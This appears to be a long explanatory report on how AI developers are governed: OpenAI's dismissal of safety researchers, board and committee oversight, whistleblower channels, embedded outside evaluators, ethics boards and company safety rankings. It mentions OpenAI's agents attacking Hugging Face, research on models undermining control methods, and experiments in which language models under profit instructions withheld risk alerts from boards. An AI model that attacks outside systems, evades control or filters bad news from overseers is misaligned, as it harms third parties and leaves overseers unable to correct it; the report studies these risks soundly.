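OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026)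 reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak disputed that last point. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

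On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story about Astra and wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. By their account, Wang had received access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they wrote, she reported it within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and had discussed this with board members and senior executives.

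They also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. They did not explain in the letter what the memo contained or who had shared it with whom.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without OpenAI's evidence. A company that holds information about dangerous capabilities must be able to punish people who mishandle it, and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. OpenAI's employees also seem willing to dissent in some ways, since Korbak and colleagues note that 394 of them had signed a petition about slowing the pace of frontier AI.

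Even if the dismissals were justified, they could leave directors knowing less. Balesni had been talking directly to board members, which lets directors check what executives report. Employees who do not know which conversation led to his dismissal may avoid all such conversations. The three asked OpenAI for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. These rules would reduce employees' fear without requiring the company to tolerate leaks.

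The SSC could ask for the investigation file and interview the three itself, but it has not said publicly whether it did. If it relied on the company's summary, it would be judging a complaint about management based on management's account.

### OpenAI's overdue answers

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, so it could not yet show when the SSC learned of the earlier incidents.

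Not For Private Gain listed what the report should contain. OpenAI would explain what part the SSC played in the decisions before the attack, how the committee was kept informed, and what it did in response. OpenAI would also give figures for the committee's money, staff and access to the company's technology, so that outsiders could compare them from year to year. These requests are reasonable, and OpenAI could meet most of them without revealing anything useful to a hacker. But OpenAI writes the report, so the report would be stronger evidence if the SSC confirmed the parts about itself.

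### Hotlines and the law

Employees can also raise concerns without going through their managers. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

California's SB 53 went further by requiring large AI developers to give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff can use it to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. This gives directors a legal right to hear some bad news that executives might prefer to withhold.

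At OpenAI, the developer is presumably the company, so SB 53 requires these reports to go to the company's directors. Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two AI researchers on the SSC, sit only on the Foundation's board. SB 53 does not guarantee that Kolter sees the reports, but he should, because the agreement with California entitles him to the information the company's directors regularly get.

A quarterly report would probably have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened less than three weeks after the June 27 warning. A hotline helps only when somebody recognises a danger and thinks colleagues are ignoring it. The team that saw the agents' messages in May had no reason to call one.

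### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. An evaluator whose career does not depend on the chief executive could tell directors things that employees would not, or notice things that employees have grown used to.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

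METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and explain which important evidence was missing. The public therefore has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, but Anthropic's directors and trustees can avoid this by asking for the full version.

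OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get access like an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them.

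| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's, including internal tools | Limited access covering training, testing and internal use of models | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
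| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on its work | Controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay secret |
| Reports to the board? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, the SSC receives the full findings |

Critics focused on the second row. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards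 exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's objection is strong in light of the Hugging Face incident. The early signs came from people who noticed something odd, and such people are more likely to mention it to a colleague than to put it in a formal test result. An evaluator who sees only the tests OpenAI selects could miss the same signs. And an employee nervous after the October dismissals may not want OpenAI to know they approached an outsider.

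Transluce (last row) will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models that it may not publish. It can also go directly to the committee if there is a dispute over access. So the committee will get at least one account of OpenAI's safety testing that the company's managers did not write. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which helps its independence, though OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part.

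METR seems to have much more access at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it has a regular line to the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over outside reviewers, so the trustees at least have an opportunity to ask. Combining METR's access with Transluce's reporting line would address more of the problem than either does alone.

### When an AI system decides what the board should see

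AI systems are also starting to do some of the filtering. If a company uses a model to summarise incident reports, what the model classes as serious affects what directors read. Two experiments from 2026 tested related problems using simulated companies.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight language models the role of a financial operations assistant at an invented manufacturer. Each model read a document with an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an internal expert. In one document, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the level that regulators required companies to record. The model then judged how serious the problem was and whether to alert the board. The study tested every model with and without a paragraph that told it to maximise profitability and warned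 against both needless alarms and missed risks.

Across 3,600 trials, the profit instruction increased the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. It had a larger effect on whether models recommended alerting the board. They did so 74.4% of the time without the instruction and 60.5% with it, a drop of nearly a fifth. The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their written reasoning, but with the instruction they more often used profit as a reason to dismiss them.

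A follow-up with four models compared different objectives. Telling the models to pursue growth or efficiency made them 9.7 points more permissive, while telling them to pursue only safety made almost no difference. Telling them to pursue both profit and safety made them 6.4 points more permissive, just short of statistical significance. The difference between the last two instructions resembles the difference between OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters and asking directors to balance profit against other interests. But the experiment tested language models, so it cannot show that human directors would respond similarly.

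The study has other limits. Because So deliberately chose cases in which a competent reviewer could go either way, fewer alerts did not necessarily mean more mistakes. When the danger was obvious, every model raised it whatever its instructions. Two of the eight models shifted by more than 15 points, but three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed. All are weaker than the models companies use in late 2026, which could be better or worse in this respect.

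In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) first found that language models screening job applicants tended to mark down people who stressed checking AI's work, even when their CVs were otherwise identical. They then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to simulate boards whose members all had the same attitude to AI. Each board voted on 154 business proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw such as an arithmetical contradiction or a breach of regulations.

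| Directors' attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The sceptical boards rejected most of the flawed proposals without turning down more of the good ones. Trust in AI explains only part of the difference, since the neutral boards also approved more than three quarters of the flawed proposals. The instructions probably explain much of the rest, because Mao and colleagues defined a sceptical director as one who emphasises verification and human oversight, so it is unsurprising that these directors checked more carefully. Copies of one model playing similar roles are also a poor substitute for people who can disagree, change their minds or consult an engineer.

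The simulated directors had one advantage over OpenAI's in June 2026, because every fatal flaw was written in the proposal in front of them.

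## Ethics boards that advise or decide from outside

Directors who want someone outside management to point out a flaw can also turn to an ethics board, a panel separate from the board of directors that advises the company on ethical questions and occasionally decides them. Its members do not choose the chief executive or set strategy, and they usually owe shareholders no fiduciary duty. In most cases the company can ignore their advice or close the panel.

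### Why companies put ethics on a separate panel

Companies use advisory panels partly to keep control, since a panel lets them hear from a child psychologist or a civil rights lawyer without giving that person a vote on the budget. The arrangement can also suit the lawyer, who as a director of an ordinary corporation would owe loyalty to its shareholders. An adviser can argue for the people a product might hurt and leave the directors to weigh that harm against the company's interests.

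Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that part-time directors who rely on management for information need an independent ally in the company, and that an ethics board could be one.

Critics of OpenAI's all-male board called for more diversity in 2023, and panels have also met some of that demand. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI named several people from outside the technology industry, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to a commission on its nonprofit's work. None of them became a director. Joy Buolamwini's objection to token board seats applies even more to a panel that can only make recommendations.

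### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. They judge each option by whether it would reduce serious harm to large numbers of people, and pay less attention to the company's legal and reputational risks.

A panel could advise the directors, review releases and research publications, help assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret its ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Reviewing releases gives it a direct chance to prevent harm, because the company can still hold a model back. But other teams may check less carefully if they expect the panel to catch their mistakes. Advising the directors will probably help most at a company where they already want to reduce risk, because the panel usually cannot make them act if they mainly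 want profit or prestige.

An ethics board's legal structure determines whether it can do more than advise. A company can agree by contract to follow the decisions of a separate organisation, but if it defies them, it faces at most a claim for breach of contract. Members of an outside ethics board do not work for the executives they criticise, but they learn about projects later than insiders do. A committee of employees hears more, but executives can dissolve it, and its members may damage their careers by objecting. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external ethics board with real power.

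A poor choice of first members can destroy a panel, so one suggestion is to have a committee with enough time and expertise choose them. Letting members choose their successors makes it harder for the company to change the panel's direction, although critics of Anthropic's trust dislike that arrangement there. Members with varied backgrounds are more likely to recognise an unprecedented danger. Senior people find it easier to get executives' attention, while celebrities may mostly add glamour. The company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

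A panel's voting rules can decide whether it objects to a product. If a panel of 12 splits 8 to 4 against a product, it can object under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule. A high threshold makes the panel less likely to act, and when a panel that only advises doesn't act, the product usually goes ahead. Also, a panel that can meet only at the company's request can't respond properly to an emergency.

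A company that pays the panel's members directly can use the money as leverage over them, so funding the panel through a trust is preferable. Members who give an hour or two a week cannot examine a complicated release in depth. Management may also send them documents late, leave things out or bury the important parts, so they need to compare management's account with those of employees, auditors and whistleblowers.

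These are reasoned judgments based on a few well-known panels, and nobody has measured how much any option reduces risk. Schuett and colleagues themselves describe an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other work.

### Four panels and their disputes

The best-known panels differ most in whether their members came from outside and whether the company had to obey them.

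| Panel | Mandate | Members | Decisive dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | Advise on the ethics of AI | 8 outsiders | Two of Google's appointments | Google closed it within about a week |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board, until 2022 | Advise on police technology | 12 outsiders | Drones armed with Tasers | Nine members resigned and Axon paused the project |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Oversee the company's human rights policy | Employees | None known; it helped shape the release of AlphaFold | DeepMind released AlphaFold |
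| Meta's Oversight Board | Make binding decisions about posts | 22 outsiders in 2023 | Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook | Facebook replaced an indefinite suspension with a two-year one |

Google planned for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned against two members. They objected mainly to Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her record on transgender rights. People could disagree about her appointment depending on whether they wanted the council to represent varied political views or to protect vulnerable groups. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council before it had given any advice, so the episode provides evidence about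 choosing members but little about whether companies listen to them.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never announced who sat on it. DeepMind's founders later tried and failed to get independent governance for the whole laboratory. From 2016, a panel of outside reviewers examined DeepMind's health business and published annual reports. In 2018 the panel urged DeepMind to be clearer about its ties to Google. Google took over the health business soon afterwards, and the panel ended.

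The Institutional Review Committee, by contrast, is inside the company. According to Schuett and colleagues, it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Employees can raise a concern while colleagues are still planning a release, which outsiders who meet a few times a year can rarely do. But the committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release that executives wanted, so the AlphaFold case is weak evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict.

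As of 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only one of these bodies whose decisions could bind the company. It can overrule Meta's decisions about whether to remove a post from Facebook or Instagram. In its most famous case, in May 2021, it upheld Trump's suspension after the attack on the US Capitol but rejected the indefinite length, and gave Facebook six months to choose and explain a proportionate penalty. Facebook chose two years.

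The Oversight Board can only make recommendations about Meta's general policies. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes.

### The authority of OpenAI's panels

OpenAI created several panels in 2025 and 2026. None of those whose terms are public can stop a product:

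| Panel | Subject | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit commission, April 2025 | The future of OpenAI's nonprofit | Recommendations |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, October 2025 | Mental health and young users | Advice and questions |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI, September 2026 | How to review and announce mathematical results | Guidance |
| Mission Advisory Council | Apparently safety, among other things | Unclear |

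OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company remains responsible for its own decisions. Council members have had some influence on details. OpenAI asked several of them which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the wording of messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. The council had eight members at launch, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, but OpenAI listed only six by June 2026.

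OpenAI set up the mathematics group after an internal model resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the speed of this progress started discussions inside the company about how to prepare mathematicians for it. The group advises on how to review and communicate results, and has no evident say over whether OpenAI trains or releases such a model.

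The Mission Advisory Council is the most obscure. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 addressed their letter to both the council and the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the recipients "hold oversight responsibility for safety", but they did not explain who sits on the council or what it can do. The letter alone is not a good reason to think the council has anything like the committee's power to halt a release.

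### Are the panels mainly for legitimacy?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that serve mainly as publicity. The timing of OpenAI's panels gives this criticism some support. When OpenAI formed the nonprofit commission, it needed the California attorney general's approval for a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and Fortune suggested that the commission could strengthen OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI announced the well-being council a month after the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots, as Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* noted.

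But members of a panel created for publicity can still disagree with the company. In July 2025 the nonprofit commission recommended that a nonprofit keep control of OpenAI, because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone (OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*). This contradicted the plan OpenAI had been pursuing when it appointed the commission, but OpenAI had publicly dropped that plan in May, so by July it could accept the advice without changing course.

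The well-being council provides a better test, because its advice conflicted with a product that OpenAI wanted to sell. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. He suggested that it would increase growth and revenue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the council's members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026. They said that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told them it planned to go ahead anyway.

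In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of the feature, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. Its system for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. That error rate would expose about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly underage users to the feature. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely.

Accounts differ on how much credit the council deserves. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) included the advisers among those whose pushback led to the retreat. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* mentioned only employees and investors. OpenAI kept to its plan after the council unanimously objected, and changed course after employees and investors, whose labour and money it needed, objected too. The council showed some independence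 by opposing a lucrative product, but there is little sign that its advice alone would have been enough.

### What Axon did after the resignations

When a company relies on a panel for legitimacy, the panel's members can also take that legitimacy away by resigning in public. Customers and employees then learn that the members no longer vouch for the company. The usual example is Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and the body cameras that most American police forces use.

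Axon's AI Ethics Board had influenced the company for several years. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data. In 2021 the company told the board about a proposed drone armed with a Taser. After more than a year of discussion, the members voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun.

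A few weeks later, after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to install armed drones and surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the members before going public, as the board's operating principles required (The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)).

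Nine members resigned on June 6, 2022, and Axon paused the project the same day. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) quoted Smith as saying the discussion had given the company "a deeper appreciation" of the issues. The resignations were probably not the only reason for the pause, because the plan had also provoked a public outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, thanked both the public and the board and described the plan as thwarted "for now".

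That caution was justified. The following year Smith announced on stage that Axon was partnering with several drone companies, The Record reported, and in July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for soldiers and police. In September 2023, more than a year after the resignations, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the armed drone in its research programme but had none for sale.

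Axon also replaced the board with one less likely to embarrass it. An Axon executive vice president leads the new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products a year. In 2023 The Markup found no reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

The old board's main success was also temporary. In December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Smith called it "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Friedman said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. He was by then a former chair and had no right to see the company's plans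 in advance.

By resigning, the nine members probably delayed the drone, but they gave up their influence over everything Axon did afterwards. Staying might not have preserved much influence, since Axon had just ignored both their vote and its promise to consult them. A credible threat to resign might have achieved more than the resignation, but Friedman's private pleas did not stop Smith, who may have doubted that most of the board would leave.

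### What binding power, money and publication changed

Of these panels, only Meta's could force its company to reverse a decision. Meta accepted this for individual posts, where a ruling seldom costs it much money. A veto over a new AI model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so executives have far more reason to refuse one. Schuett and colleagues raised the possibility of letting an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a version of that power, and OpenAI gave a committee of directors the power to halt releases. Both companies built their strongest checks into their formal governance and gave outside advisers no part in them.

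Independent funding seems to help a panel do its work more than it helps the panel win disputes. Meta funded its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, with an annual budget of $20 million. Members work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. With 12 members and two official meetings a year, that comes to $180,000 annually, less than 1% of the Oversight Board's budget. Meta could not threaten to cut off its board's immediate funding after an unwelcome ruling, but the ruling was effective because Meta had agreed to obey it.

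The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings of Axon's ethics board, did its research and drafted its reports. In January 2023 the Policing Project (2023) and the board's nine former members published a report on armed drones that the members had begun before resigning. They recommended that a human should always make the decision to use force and that local lawmakers should have to approve the drones. Axon had no control over this report, although it could remove the board's earlier reports from its own website.

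OpenAI's well-being council had no regular way to publish its advice, so the public learned from a newspaper, about two months after the meeting, that the council had unanimously objected to a planned feature. By then, OpenAI had already postponed it. If the council had published its advice in January, parents, regulators and investors could have challenged the plan while OpenAI still intended to launch the feature within weeks.

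## Whether differently governed companies behave differently

Comparing companies is the closest available test of whether a different board would have led OpenAI to listen sooner in the dispute over its "adult mode". If control of the board matters, a company that answers to a mission body should treat safety differently from one that answers to its founder or to ordinary shareholders.

### Five companies compared

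The table covers five leading developers and is based mostly on the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

| Company | Control | Safety framework | Safety report at release | Outside testing | Models held back in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission body | The most detailed; dropped its unilateral pause in February | Published with Mythos in April | Governments and others tested Mythos; no independent audit | Mythos |
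| OpenAI | Mission body | Detailed; executives can override the advisory group | Published with GPT-6 Astra in September | Extensive, but some came after wide internal use | GPT-5.6, at the government's request; GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Meta | Founder | Strong on how harm might happen; gives the board no power over releases | Weak record of disclosure | More than before | No well-documented case |
| xAI | Founder | Names nobody who decides | None with Grok 4 in July 2025 | Little evidence | No well-documented case |
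| Google DeepMind | Listed parent | Unclear who can halt a release | Model cards, slightly less detailed than the leaders' | Yes, but no formal audit | No well-documented case |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with bodies charged with upholding a mission, look the most careful. But Google DeepMind is not far behind, and the two founder-controlled companies differ a good deal. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, is an imperfect example of an ordinary listed company because its founders still hold a narrow majority of the votes.

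The companies differed more sharply over military contracts. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. xAI offered its systems to the military "without ideological constraints". Giving up revenue is much better evidence of a company's priorities than publishing a policy. However, it was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who rejected the demand, so the refusal may reflect a founder's convictions more than the trust's influence. OpenAI, which also has a body meant to protect its mission, reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave up earlier bans on military use.

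### How the safety index graded them

For the index, seven experts in AI safety and governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

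The companies with mission bodies received the two highest grades, but OpenAI scored only 0.27 points above Google DeepMind. The gap between Google DeepMind and xAI is five times as large, though neither has a mission body, so other differences between companies can affect the grades more than whatever separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind.

Part of the leaders' advantage comes from how the experts awarded the grades, because one of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. A company can therefore earn credit for having a mission body even if that body never changes a decision. But the order is the same without the governance grade. The other five letter grades, converted back into numbers, average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta.

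Changes over time fit less well with the idea that who controls a company determines how it behaves. Since the previous index, in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, although Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk controlled their companies throughout. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C during its first months under the restructuring that confirmed its safety committee's power to halt releases.

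The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Companies also get credit on some indicators for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its outlook, such as by answering its survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The evidence stops on June 3, 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

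### Scores for written promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only what companies promised. It scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

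Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% to 34% with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in risk governance, at 20% versus 75%. Boards and risk committees have a long history in other industries, so AI companies could adopt better arrangements that already exist.

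OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on oversight by the board. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board received safety reports and approved the policy but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. On a separate criterion for oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the rest scored zero.

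The next table sets some of these results beside the index, which did not grade Microsoft, Amazon or Naver.

| Company | Control | Framework, overall | Risk governance | Board oversight | Index score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission body | 34% | 49% | 25% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Mission body | 33% | 35% | 90% | 2.28 |
| Meta | Founder | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 1.32 |
| xAI | Founder | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0.65 |
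| Google DeepMind | Listed parent | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Listed company | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | Not graded |
| Amazon | Listed company | 18% | 21% | 10% or less | Not graded |
| Naver | Listed company | 10% | 18% | 90% | Not graded |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead again, and founder-controlled companies score about the same as listed ones. But strong board oversight on paper did not come with a strong framework. Naver's document gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, but the company scored only 10% overall. A board that makes the final decision can't do much if the company has not promised to look for many dangers or said how it would respond to them.

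### Why a written policy is weak evidence of conduct

Stelling and colleagues caution that they checked only whether a framework contains a commitment and could not judge its quality. A company could earn a high score for setting danger thresholds even if it set them too high for any model to cross in time. A company could also take precautions it never publishes, which the scores would not count.

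xAI shows how a company can fall short of its own words. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which came out the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. Anyone reading only the final text would see no breach.

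A framework's wording can also become weaker while the company's governance structure stays the same. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that would take part in governance. Its third replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". This change lowered the company's score, but the councils may have kept meeting as before.

The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 75% for its trust reflected a policy under which the company promised to give the trustees safety reports and consult them on changes, but Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Evaluators can also have ties to the companies they score. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third overall and beat OpenAI on risk governance. The researchers disclose SaferAI's involvement.

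Even a company with a detailed policy and a good reputation can face disputes about whether it followed the policy. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic published its analysis of a new model's risks later than its own rules required. The argument depends partly on when the model counted as publicly deployed, which is hard for outsiders to determine.

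OpenAI's 90% for board oversight has better support than most of these scores because there is also evidence of what the committee did. Zico Kolter testified that it had formally asked for two delays, whereas the score would have been the same if the committee had never met.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Mythos was the most prominent model that a leading company withheld in 2026. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to give defenders a head start.

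Of the possible explanations, Anthropic's governance has the least direct support. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, and its assessment under that policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The system card's account of the release decision mentions neither the board nor the trust. The trust's appointees had become a majority of the board only that month. The directors could still have influenced the decision privately.

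The founders' beliefs fit the facts better. Before Anthropic let most of its staff use an early version of the model in February, it held its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage the company's own systems. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model whose developer at first refused to release it at all. Amodei worked on GPT-2 before he left to co-found Anthropic, and his involvement in both decisions suggests that his outlook mattered. But OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, so both decisions came from organisations with a formal mission, and the precedent can't separate his influence from that of the organisations' structure.

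Fear of legal trouble would also have been a reason to hold Mythos back. Mowshowitz argues that an open release would have given attackers exploits for essentially all the world's software. That harm would have been fast and easy to trace, and it would have fallen partly on technology companies with large legal departments, so a company that cared only about profit might well have made the same decision.

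Sceptics suspected a simpler commercial reason, that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve the model. The Information reported that Anthropic had accidentally made public a draft post describing Mythos as "very expensive" to serve and not yet efficient enough for a general release. In April, Fortune (2026) described outages and limits on use at peak hours. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that the suspicion had grown as outside analysis cast doubt on how large an advance Mythos was. Anthropic maintained that its only motive was safety.

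The draft post suggests that cost affected the timing. It also means that Anthropic lost little by waiting. Its revenue was already running at $30 billion a year and its servers were overloaded, so it gave up fewer sales than a company with idle machines would have. But a shortage of computers doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers who would use the model for defence, when it could have charged a very high price or rationed access by queue.

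Later events give more support to the safety explanation. In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model called Fable 5 to the public, and a product executive told Fortune (2026) that this was "very much due to" greater confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. If computing capacity had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep restricting Mythos 5. However, the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, so commercial considerations were still present.

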